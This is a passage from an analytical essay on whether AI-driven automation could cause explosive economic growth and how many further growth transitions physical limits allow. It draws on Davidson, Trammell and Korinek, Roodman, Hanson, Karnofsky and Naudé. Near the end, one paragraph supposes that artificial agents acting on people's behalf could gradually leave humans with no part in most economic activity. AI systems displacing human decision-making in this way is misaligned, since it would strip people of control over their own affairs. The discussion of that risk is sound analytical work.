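Aggregate figures could also hide an early acceleration in technology. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Steady growth in output before industrialization would therefore not prove that people were inventing at a steady rate.

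### Evidence that could settle it

Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That is fair for the record as a whole, but the evidence for the period between the spread of farming and 1500 is too weak to distinguish a small positive scale effect from none.

Better archaeological series could narrow this down. Researchers would need to date the arrival of farming from seeds and tools, independently of the population curve, and then measure growth in the millennia after farming was established. If growth depends on population size, it should speed up again during those millennia as populations rise, whereas if farming was a separate growth mode, the growth rate should show no lasting upward trend until industry approached. Genetic data could help only if geneticists could separate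 changes in total population from migration and the replacement of one group by another.

A fair comparison would also treat random shocks the same way under both hypotheses and score them on data they had not been fitted to, much as Jones and colleagues did for productivity. Christiano thought that only China's population series could provide meaningful evidence by itself, and he expected it to fit continuous acceleration once the model allowed for enough noise.

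The expected difference between accelerating and exponential growth is small, so it is difficult to test for even with good data. On Kremer's figures, population rose about 3.2-fold between 1 CE and 1650. With a scale effect of 0.55, the growth rate should have nearly doubled over that period, whereas under exponential growth it should have stayed the same. Wars, plagues and new crops changed growth rates by more than that within a single region, so researchers would need data from many regions with largely separate histories to distinguish the two patterns.

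## Whether another transition is likely to follow

Growth accelerated while extra output led to extra people, some of whom had new ideas. Now that richer families no longer have more children, another transition would probably need a different source of ideas that an economy can buy with its output.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, mentions artificial wombs, genetic engineering and computer emulations of human brains as possible causes of another transition. Population would also rise with output again if everyone chose to have as many children as biologically possible. But Davidson, like Hanson, is mainly interested in machines that could do the work of people.

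### Machines as additional workers

Suppose a company starts selling robots that can do any job for less than a person's wage. An economy could then invest its output in more workers, as it now invests in buildings and equipment. More output would pay for more robots, some of the robots would do research, and their ideas would raise output again. This would restore the ideas feedback loop without a change in birth rates.

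Ordinary machines do not have this effect because they need people to run them. In Davidson's example, handing out more laptops raises output at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use another one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the elasticity between capital and labour is currently no higher than one, so the scarcer of the two holds back output. If it were above one, enough capital could replace any worker.

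In their simplest case, machines replace people perfectly:

Y = aK + bL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, and a and b are the output per machine and per person. If output consists of machines, a is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The number of machines then grows exponentially even if their design never improves. Better designs make growth accelerate, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

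Trammell and Korinek add that full automation doesn't require machines to get cheaper. If a machine could do all human work at some fixed cost in output, wages would eventually rise high enough to make it worth building. Even additive growth would eventually be enough, since it raises incomes without limit. But this argument doesn't show when full automation would happen, and it holds only if such machines are possible.

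### How strong the feedback must be

Ideas may become harder to find faster than the economy can add researchers. A standard equation for the growth of technology includes both effects:

A' = A^φ·L^λ

A is now the level of technology, A' is its yearly gain, and L is research labour, whether human or machine. A one per cent rise in research labour raises the yearly gain by λ per cent. If research labour stays the same, a one per cent improvement in technology changes the yearly gain by φ per cent. Dividing A' by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(φ−1)·L^λ. When φ is less than one, a fixed amount of research labour produces slower percentage growth as technology advances, so 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

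Now suppose that a one per cent improvement in technology lets the economy support m per cent more research labour, so that L = A^m. Then

A'/A = A^(λm − (1 − φ))

Growth accelerates when λm is greater than 1 − φ, slows down when λm is smaller, and is exponential when the two are equal.

Work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States implies that a 1 per cent advance in technology makes research about 3 per cent less productive, so 1 − φ is about 3. If λ is 1, the threshold for m is also about 3. The table shows one economy above this threshold and one below it, both starting with technology growing at 1 per cent a year.

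| Year | Technology, m = 4 | Growth rate, m = 4 | Technology, m = 2 | Growth rate, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.5 | 0.67% |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 1.75 | 0.57% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.53% |

With m = 4, growth is strictly hyperbolic and reaches a singularity in year 100. With m = 2, technology improves by the same amount every year, which is the additive pattern that Philippon, and later Jones and colleagues, found in productivity data. Ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both economies, so we can't tell whether growth will accelerate from the finding that research is getting harder alone.

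In Kremer's model of farming societies, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supported about 3 per cent more people. That would be just at the threshold if ideas had been as hard to find then as they are now. In rich countries today, extra output hardly increases the population, so m is close to zero for human researchers, except to the extent that a richer society moves more of its people into research. Technology can then grow steadily only if research labour grows for other reasons. With the values above, research labour would have to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent.

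Machines could make m much larger. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work and only land and other natural resources are in fixed supply. If these resources earn a share n of all income, output eventually grows 1/n times as fast as technology. Trammell and Korinek put this share below 5 per cent, so output would grow at least 20 times as fast. Technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would raise output by 20 per cent a year. In an economy with a fixed workforce, where capital earns about a third of income as it does now, the same improvement would raise output by 1.5 per cent a year. If the number of machine researchers grew as fast as output, m would also be about 20, far above the threshold of 3.

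The figure of 20 applies only after the economy has had time to build all the machines it can support, and only if the resource share stays low. If some scarce resource had no substitute, its share of income would rise towards 100 per cent and growth would stall. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is far off, because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

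They are less confident about automating research while people continue to do other work. Growth might accelerate if many automated researchers could work on different problems at once. But if research has to proceed in a fixed order, λ is small, and a million researchers may finish little sooner than a thousand.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson combines economists' existing models of how automation could speed up growth with the historical record to ask whether automation could cause explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growing by more than 30 per cent a year. That is about ten times the current rate. Growth also rose tenfold between 1400 and the early twentieth century, from 0.3 to 3 per cent a year on Roodman's data.

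He gives three arguments, one of which is historical. Growth accelerated when output could produce more workers, so if machines make that possible again, we should expect it to accelerate again. This argument depends on Kremer's explanation of the past, which we can neither confirm nor refute from the record before 1800. Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably played an important role but acknowledges that something else changed around the industrial revolution.

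Another argument starts from models that economists built to explain steady modern growth, so it doesn't depend on ancient history. Changing one assumption, so that capital can readily replace labour, typically leads these models to predict explosive growth. This is better support for the conditional claim that full automation would speed up growth, but it doesn't show whether full automation will happen.

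The remaining argument is that economists don't fully understand why growth rose so much in the past, so about 120 years of steady growth in rich countries should not make anyone certain that it won't rise again. This is a good reason to set the probability above zero, but it gives little help in deciding how far above.

Davidson also considers the objection that no large economy has ever grown at close to 30 per cent a year. He replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth rates of 1400 and 1900. He adds that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018 and that some businesses grow by 30 per cent a year. These comparisons offer limited support because China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere and, as Hanson pointed out, parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole.

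Davidson takes more seriously a 2021 study by the economist William Nordhaus, which looked for early signs of explosive growth and found none. Davidson concludes that such growth is unlikely within about two decades. He also gives weight to practical limits, such as regulation, mining, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. But he thinks explosive growth could still happen if just one country removed these obstacles, and he sees a less than 50 per cent chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30 per cent.

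He estimates a chance of more than 10 per cent of explosive growth by 2100, by multiplying a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth then follows. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as population growth slows. He thinks it about 75 per cent likely that a growing population ultimately explains the steady growth of incomes in recent times.

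The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All thought it at least 90 per cent likely that yearly growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 per cent, and their answers imply a chance of explosive growth well below 1 per cent. However, the survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and had no questions about extreme outcomes. On average, the economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

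### Research fields that speed each other up

Better computer chips can help people write better software, and better software can help them design chips. A single equation for technology leaves out this feedback because it treats all research as one activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where discoveries in one sector can aid research in others. Output adds a second feedback loop because a richer economy can pay for more research.

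Predicting whether growth will accelerate requires knowing, for each pair of sectors, how much progress in one speeds up progress in the other. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.7 per cent and the yearly gain in hardware by 0.4 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises the yearly gain in hardware by 0.7 per cent and in software by 0.4 per cent. Neither sector's growth would accelerate by itself, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent. Growth then accelerates, because the yearly gains rise by a larger percentage than the technologies do.

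With many sectors, the four numbers become a larger table, or matrix. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one, and in the example it is 1.1. Davidson and his co-authors find that growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

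They also ran a simple simulation with constants based on trends in artificial intelligence. When machines did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. This suggests that explosive growth might not require full automation of the economy, though it is not a forecast of infinite output. The result depends on extending trends from one fast-moving field, and the six years begin only when software research no longer needs people.

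### Tasks that stay slow

Automation can speed up most of a process without speeding up the whole much. Suppose training a computer system involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power. Cutting one step's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to zero reduces the total only to 50, so progress on that step alone can at most double efficiency.

The same arithmetic applies to an economy. If tasks that now take up a tenth of all labour could not be automated or avoided, making every other task free would raise output at most tenfold, as everyone moved into the remaining tasks. Output growing by 30 per cent a year would reach that ceiling in about nine years. This growth would be explosive, but it would be a very short growth mode compared with Hanson's past modes, which each multiplied output by a few hundred.

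Some tasks may stay slow because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Others may depend on physical processes that machines cannot speed up, such as growing a crop or testing a drug.

Davidson replies that people may eventually automate every essential task or reorganize work to do without the slow ones. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the example above, the ceiling rises whenever the share of labour that people still have to do falls. To sustain growth of 30 per cent a year, that share would have to fall by about 23 per cent every year. The disagreement is partly about whether the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest. Past automation is a limited guide, since people have always been available to do whatever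 machines could not.

AI research may have its own bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of automated researchers grows faster than the supply of chips, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Nine economists who reviewed the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considered the findings inconclusive.

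Investment in chips could relieve this shortage for a time, but it cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. If spending on computing began at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would use up all output in just over four years. For that growth to continue, the feedback would have to raise output before then.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

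The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a more ambitious claim, that self-improving artificial intelligence will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this requires implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas become harder to find, processes run into bottlenecks, and physical limits eventually apply. He also points out that huge increases in computing power often bring only modest improvements. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength.

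Growth models can include these difficulties without ruling out acceleration. The condition λm > 1 − φ already accounts for the rising difficulty of ideas. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many artificial intelligence test results into one score, each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points. This is the straight-line pattern that Thorstad describes, and it can still meet the condition if the line is steep enough. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much additional research those points make possible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 15 per cent more research per point would be enough.

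Thorstad has a better case about how long an acceleration could last. For a long acceleration, the feedback must stay above the threshold through many doublings, even as the easy improvements run out and new bottlenecks appear. Models that hold φ and λ constant assume that it does. His objection is weaker against the claim that another transition will happen, because a transition doesn't require machines vastly more intelligent than people. Machines of ordinary human ability could be enough if the economy could build them cheaply and in large numbers.

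### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Rich countries have been automating work for more than a century, with tractors, assembly lines and computers, yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. If automation speeds up growth, we might expect to have seen some acceleration by now.

Davidson replies that automating a fixed set of tasks gives growth only a temporary boost. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth stays higher only if automation keeps spreading to more tasks. A century of automation at a fairly constant pace could therefore have helped keep growth steady without raising it. On this view, explosive growth would require automation to spread much faster than before and to reach nearly all kinds of work, including research.

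The reply explains why growth has not accelerated, but so do theories in which it never will. In a model by the economist Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, yet growth stays constant because new firms keep entering the market and spread research spending more thinly. If something similar happens in reality, it might also absorb the gains from automated research. Davidson doubts Peretto's version because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population and that banning new firms would lead to infinite output. Even so, the model made him think steady growth is slightly more likely to continue.

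Steady growth in the past is good evidence that the kinds of machines people have already used will not cause an acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about machines that can replace researchers, since no economy has had them in large numbers.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

World output shows no sign of a transition so far. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of about 3 per cent for 2026, well within the normal range. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that artificial intelligence had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

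An acceleration might begin within research before it affected the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether artificial intelligence could keep speeding up its own improvement without additional staff or chips. Their condition is a version of the one above:

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, corresponds to λ/(1 − φ). It is about 1 on their figures, because the efficiency of training methods and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The quantity c, about 6.5, measures how strongly more efficient methods raise a system's score on the Epoch index. The quantity e is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the index, and must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

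Nobody has measured e directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the developer Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that the company's models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

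The inputs to this estimate could be too high or too low. Engineers may overestimate how much the models help them, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent per point. But they also cite a study in which the efficiency of training methods rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. Research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion is therefore plausible but far from certain.

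Feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress. At 9 per cent per point, r × e × c is a little under 0.6, which in the same equations more than doubles the rate of progress from adding staff and chips. A value of 0.9 would multiply that rate by ten. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal without becoming self-sustaining, and then slow when companies could no longer add chips so quickly.

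Some evidence suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In tests of research decisions at Anthropic, a newer model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. These figures come from companies that sell the technology, and greater use of a tool doesn't show how much more progress it produces.

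Two of the nine economists called their calculation "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), a research organization that measures what artificial intelligence can do. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration could also stay largely within software. Machines improve most easily at tasks where they can quickly check the result, such as programming and mathematics. They might become much better at improving themselves while making little difference to farming, construction or care. World output would grow faster only if the gains spread to most kinds of work. Public opposition could also delay that spread. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

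Artificial intelligence that can do most research seems more likely to arrive this century than it did when Davidson wrote in 2021, but there is still almost no evidence on whether explosive growth would follow. Someone who raised his probability of such AI arriving from 30 to 60 per cent, but kept his one-in-three chance that it would lead to explosive growth, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 20 per cent.

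## How many transitions could come after the next one

If machines that can do research push the world economy into much faster growth, that change might be the last of its kind or the start of a series. Models of accelerating growth don't imply that it would be the last. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate keeps rising however large the economy gets, and Hanson's formula allows another growth mode after any number of earlier ones.

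Each later change should also come sooner than the one before. Hanson suggested that new modes become possible when the economy reaches certain sizes. If so, an economy that doubles every few months would get from one size to the next far sooner than one that doubles every 23 years, and a series of modes could fit into a short time.

Fast growth also reaches physical limits sooner. In a passage that Cold Takes quotes, Hanson writes that even if the next mode were slow, with a doubling time of two years, and unusually long, with twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years. He does not know how many faster modes could follow, but he expects the economy to reach fundamental limits "within a few decades at most". The number of later transitions therefore depends mainly on how much growth is possible in total.

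### Room for growth in energy use

Nearly everything an economy produces takes energy, so the available energy roughly measures the room for growth. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) puts human power use at about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

The rest is arithmetic, not a forecast. Suppose that output grows 250-fold after each transition, in line with Hanson's finding that each past mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and that a unit of output always takes as much energy as it does today. If r is the available power divided by current use, the number of transitions that fit is

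N = ln r / ln 250

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an economy that gets a thousand times more output from each unit of energy.

| Energy source | Multiple of current use | Transitions, energy per unit of output fixed | Transitions, 1,000 times more output per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,700 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.6 | 6.8 |
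| All stars in the Milky Way | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 10.1 | 11.4 |

These counts include the next transition. If energy per unit of output stays fixed, sunlight on Earth could support less than one more after it, and the Sun's whole output could support four or five. Across Hanson's range for growth within a mode, 190-fold to 590-fold, the totals vary only from 1.4 to 1.7 on Earth and from 4.8 to 5.8 around the Sun. A century of growth at 3 per cent a year before the next transition would reduce each total by about half a transition.

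Even the figure for the Earth is a high estimate. Naudé reports that an economy running entirely on renewable energy and growing at about 1.8 per cent a year would need solar panels on every square metre of land within 250 to 300 years. By then the economy would have grown roughly 90- to 210-fold, slightly less than one transition's worth of growth.

Nuclear fusion or solar panels in space would avoid the shortage of land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and this heat would add to the warming from sunlight. Naudé calculates that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, close to its historical rate, then after 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The average surface temperature would by then be about 83°C, and the oceans would boil about 14 years later.

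By the same formula, a 250-fold rise in energy use, all of it from such added sources, would warm the Earth by about 2.6°C through waste heat alone, before any climate feedbacks. A second 250-fold rise would take the average temperature above 240°C. If energy use keeps pace with output, the Earth might barely support the next transition, but the growth after any later one would have to happen mostly in space.

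The Milky Way's figure, which treats its 100 billion stars as copies of the Sun, is a poor guide to how many transitions could follow, because nothing travels faster than light. If a civilization expands in all directions at close to that speed, the number of stars within its reach grows with the cube of the time elapsed, so the number doubles each time the time elapsed rises by about 26 per cent. After a thousand years of expansion, the next doubling would take another 260 years, far longer than a doubling of output takes now. Other stars could keep an economy growing for a very long time, but they could not supply energy fast enough for a series of ever faster growth modes.

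Additional matter would not prolong growth much either. According to *The future of growth*, converting all the galaxy's remaining ordinary matter into stars would extend 2.3 per cent annual growth in energy use by only about 50 years, or about a fifth of a transition.

### More output from the same energy

The number of transitions rises slowly with efficiency because the formula uses logarithms. A tenfold increase in output per unit of energy adds only 0.4 of a transition, and adding a whole one takes a 250-fold increase.

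Many machines have little room left to improve. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites electric pumps and motors, which are around 90 per cent efficient, and the best solar panels, which exceed 40 per cent. Perfect motors would add 0.02 of a transition, and perfect panels less than 0.2. A commenter on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* called such examples "seriously cherry picked". The criticism has some merit, because a motor can be near its limit while the factory around it wastes most of what it makes, and people may find other ways to get the same benefit with far less energy.

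Computing has much more room for efficiency gains. The Landauer limit, which Naudé describes, is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's computers use far more than that. If an economy consisted mostly of computation, becoming a million times more efficient would allow two and a half more transitions. A future economy of machine minds might consist mostly of computation, but an economy that still had to grow food and build houses would not.

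Some economists would object that energy use need not keep up with output. If energy use always grew half as fast as output, the number of possible transitions would double, to about 3 on Earth and 11 around the Sun. But by the eleventh transition, each unit of energy would have to produce about 20 trillion times as much output as it does now. For output to grow with no increase in energy use, it would have to consist almost entirely of things whose value depended little on physical quantities.

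### Karnofsky's limit

The supply of matter could also limit growth. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers how long the world economy could keep growing by 2 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of the richest economies. At that rate, it would double every 35 years and be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy.

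Karnofsky concludes that present growth must give way to stagnation, explosion or collapse. If growth exploded, the economy would reach the limit much sooner, within about 250 years if output doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month. He also infers that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, since growth cannot continue at today's rate for many more than 80 centuries.

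His limit, based on the number of atoms, is about 29 transitions away, counting one transition for each 250-fold period of growth. Energy is a much tighter limit. He mentions a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would exhaust all the galaxy's stars within 2,500 years. So although the number of atoms is a good argument against endless growth, it is a poor way to estimate how many transitions lie ahead.

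Some readers replied that people could keep finding ways to make life better without using more material. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is possible but tries to show how strange it would have to become. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10⁷ times the world's current annual output. (Karnofsky's own figure is ten times higher, but a year has only about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.) Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would pass that total in about 9,000 years.

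The same numbers can be used to argue for more transitions. If today's population had such years while using no more energy than now, the value of output would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ times higher, enough for just over seven transitions. Value that isn't tied to energy could therefore add more to the count than harnessing the entire Sun. Karnofsky doubts that the increase would be spread over several transitions. He thinks anyone who knew how to arrange matter to produce so much value would soon get close to the best possible arrangement, so the whole increase would come as one enormous change.

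He admits that none of this proves that 2 per cent growth must end. It makes thousands of years of such growth very hard to believe, but it leaves out the possibility that percentage growth keeps falling. If productivity rises by constant amounts, as Philippon found for recent decades, American productivity will be only about 70 times its present level in 8,200 years. Growth could then stay within the limit without an explosion or collapse, and there might be no further transition at all.

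A limit so far away may also seem irrelevant. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky explains that he tries to look at growth as someone billions of years old would, for whom the present rate has only just begun. This is a reasonable way to see that recent growth is unusual, but we can't use it to predict whether the change will come this century or 3,000 years from now.

### Naudé's case for an early end

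Naudé thinks that humanity is already in its final phase. He borrows the "hard steps" model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter developed to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period. If k unlikely steps must all happen in sequence, the chance that they have happened by time t is roughly proportional to

t^k

With k = 6, a planet is 64 times more likely to have completed all the steps by the end of the period than by halfway through it. Most planets that complete all the steps therefore do so near the end of the time available.

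Naudé lists six hard steps to the industrial revolution: a large population, accumulated knowledge, the demographic transition, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. Because industry came so late in human history, he infers that it probably came near the end of that history. The next hard step would be to become a spacefaring civilization, and he thinks humanity will probably fail to take it.

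The inference is weak because it needs a deadline, and nobody knows of one for human history. Carter had one, since the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Without a known deadline, the late arrival of industry after 300,000 years does not imply that little time remains. The economic data do not support six steps either. When Naudé fitted the power law to existing estimates of world output before 1700, he got an exponent of 0.6. He then constructed a new series in which the exponent was 6.

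He also uses estimates that assume people alive today occupy a typical place in history. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If we are equally likely to be in the first or second half of all births, there is an even chance that humanity will end before another 117 billion are born, which would take about 870 years at the current birth rate. A similar argument gives industrial civilization, which he dates from 1700, a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 8 and 13,000 more years.

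Such estimates put a limit on how long humanity has left but not on how many transitions it will go through. If economic output doubled every two weeks and each unit of output took as much energy as it does today, then after 44 doublings, or less than two years, the economy would use more power than the Sun emits.

Naudé's calculation of waste heat is much sounder. He assumes that an artificial superintelligence raises growth to 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, in which case the oceans would boil after about 30 years. (He also gives a figure of 26 years, which leaves out the factor of 0.9.) Output would by then have grown about 35,000-fold, or 1.9 transitions' worth, so the result agrees with the rough count for the Earth. The calculation rules out that much energy use on this planet, but not growth elsewhere or a decision to stop long before the temperature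 becomes dangerous.

### Collapse during the explosion

An economy might also ruin something it depends on well before it meets a limit of this kind. Roodman simulated this by adding natural resources to his model of an economy in which output is reinvested in every input:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

R' = 0.001R − 0.01Y

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is skills and R is the stock of natural resources. The stock renews itself by 0.1 per cent a year, and each unit of output destroys 0.01 units of it. The stock therefore grows when yearly output is less than a tenth of its size.

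For most of the simulated history, output is small enough for the stock of resources to grow, and this growth brings the economic explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then output soars, resources plunge, and output falls to zero almost at once.

The fall is so abrupt because the exponent on R is small. If the other inputs stay the same, losing half the resources lowers output by only 7 per cent, and losing 99.9 per cent of them cuts it in half. Explosive growth in the other inputs more than offsets such losses, so the economy keeps expanding and depletes the stock faster. Rising output would be a poor sign of safety, because production is impossible without resources and a fast enough expansion exhausts them in a finite time.

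Roodman hopes that the simulation is unrealistic. In it, each unit of output always does the same damage, whereas people might switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water or store carbon. He also finds it awkward to treat depletion as negative investment, but he saw no better way to include it in this kind of model. The result is still useful because it shows a specific way the series could end at the next transition, and it doesn't depend on the size of the Sun.

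In the equation, a resource stock that falls to zero can never recover. A real collapse might leave some resources, and these would double in about 700 years if they grew at 0.1 per cent a year. The survivors might eventually industrialize again. Naudé considers such a cycle, in which people repeatedly collapse into subsistence and never become rich enough to leave the planet. Humanity could then pass through many transitions without advancing beyond its current level.

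### Technological maturity

Discoveries could run out before energy does. Technological maturity is the state in which people or their machines have found nearly all feasible technology. Karnofsky thinks an explosion of scientific progress could lead directly to it. If that happened, the next transition would be the last one that new technology could cause.

Later transitions might merge into the next one if machine researchers were so numerous and fast that they did thousands of years of human research in a few decades. There would then be no plateau between sets of discoveries like the thousands of years of farming between the start of agriculture and industry. But many discoveries depend on experiments, materials and large machines, which take time to build. Some may become possible only after the economy has grown a great deal, which could divide progress into several transitions again.

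Growth could continue after technological maturity. An economy that knew how to use all the Sun's energy would still have to build the equipment, and its output might rise by many orders of magnitude in the meantime, though no major invention would be left to raise its growth rate again. Conversely, a civilization that had reached the limit of its energy supply might continue to make discoveries for a long time with hardly any growth.

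Technological maturity would be difficult to recognize. Electric motors are close to a limit that physicists can calculate, but for most technology nobody can list what remains to be discovered. A thousand years without a major discovery might mean that none were left, or only that the next one was unusually hard. Foragers lived through much longer periods of slow change before farming and industry emerged.

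### What to count

Even if everyone agreed about the limits, the number of transitions would still depend on what counts as one. The definition based on growth is the easiest to apply to the past, but the count it gives varies by model. The table compares Hanson's modes with a smooth curve that has Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, assuming fixed energy per unit of output for both.

| What counts as one transition | Growth in output it takes | Number on Earth's sunlight | Number on the Sun's whole output |
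|---|---|---|---|
| One of Hanson's modes | 250-fold | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| A hundredfold rise in the growth rate | 4,300-fold | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| A tenfold rise in the growth rate | 66-fold | 2.2 | 7.3 |

One problem with smooth acceleration is that a hyperbolic curve contains infinitely many tenfold rises. The physical limit of the Sun's output would restrict them to about seven.

Counting technologies gives more transitions. Karnofsky mentions a history of science and discovery by Isaac Asimov that begins in 4 million BCE and spends 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500. Someone who counted major inventions would find dozens within the industrial era alone, although, as Karnofsky acknowledges, such books may favour the recent past. François Meyer, whose 1947 work Roodman describes, identified only four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE, but Hanson's model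 has just two transitions over the same period. Each of Meyer's intervals is about 40 per cent as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern would put the next upswing in about 2010 and infinitely many more before 2200, which mainly shows how risky it is to extrapolate from four dates.

A transition could also be a change in who makes decisions. A reader of a newsletter by the research organization Forethought suggested that artificial agents might negotiate, sign contracts and trade on people's behalf. If this were handled badly, humans could be left with no part in most economic activity. The change could happen gradually and at ordinary growth rates, so neither Hanson nor Roodman would count it as a transition. There is no physical limit on the number of such changes. Power might change hands many times within a single growth mode, or a permanent dictatorship might prevent it from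 ever changing hands again.

Growth alone is a poor guide to danger. Nuclear weapons created a new way to destroy civilization, but they appeared in the middle of the industrial era without any comparable jump in the growth rate, so a count of growth modes would leave them out. A count of dangerous technologies would include them, but such a list can be made arbitrarily long, while limits on energy keep the number of growth modes small.

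The number of transitions and the risk of each one have to be based on the same definition of a transition. Suppose there are five transitions, each with a 10 per cent risk, which gives a 59 per cent chance of surviving them all. Splitting each into two smaller transitions does not make the future more dangerous, so each of the ten would carry a risk of about 5 per cent. Keeping the risk at 10 per cent would lower the chance of survival to 35 per cent only because the definition had changed.

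## How survival across several transitions is calculated

Once we have settled what counts as a transition, we can work out the chance of surviving a series from the risk of each one. Suppose n transitions lie ahead. Let p₁ be the risk of existential catastrophe at the first, p₂ the risk at the second, and so on. The chance of getting through all of them is

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

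and the cumulative risk is 1 − S.

Each risk in the formula is conditional on humanity having survived all the earlier transitions. Suppose someone today estimates a 12.8 per cent chance that the third transition will destroy humanity. If the first two transitions each carry a 20 per cent risk, humanity has only a 64 per cent chance of reaching the third. The risk if humanity reaches it is therefore 12.8 / 64, or 20 per cent, which is the figure to use in the formula.

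| Transitions | Survival at 1% risk each | Survival at 10% | Survival at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 80% |
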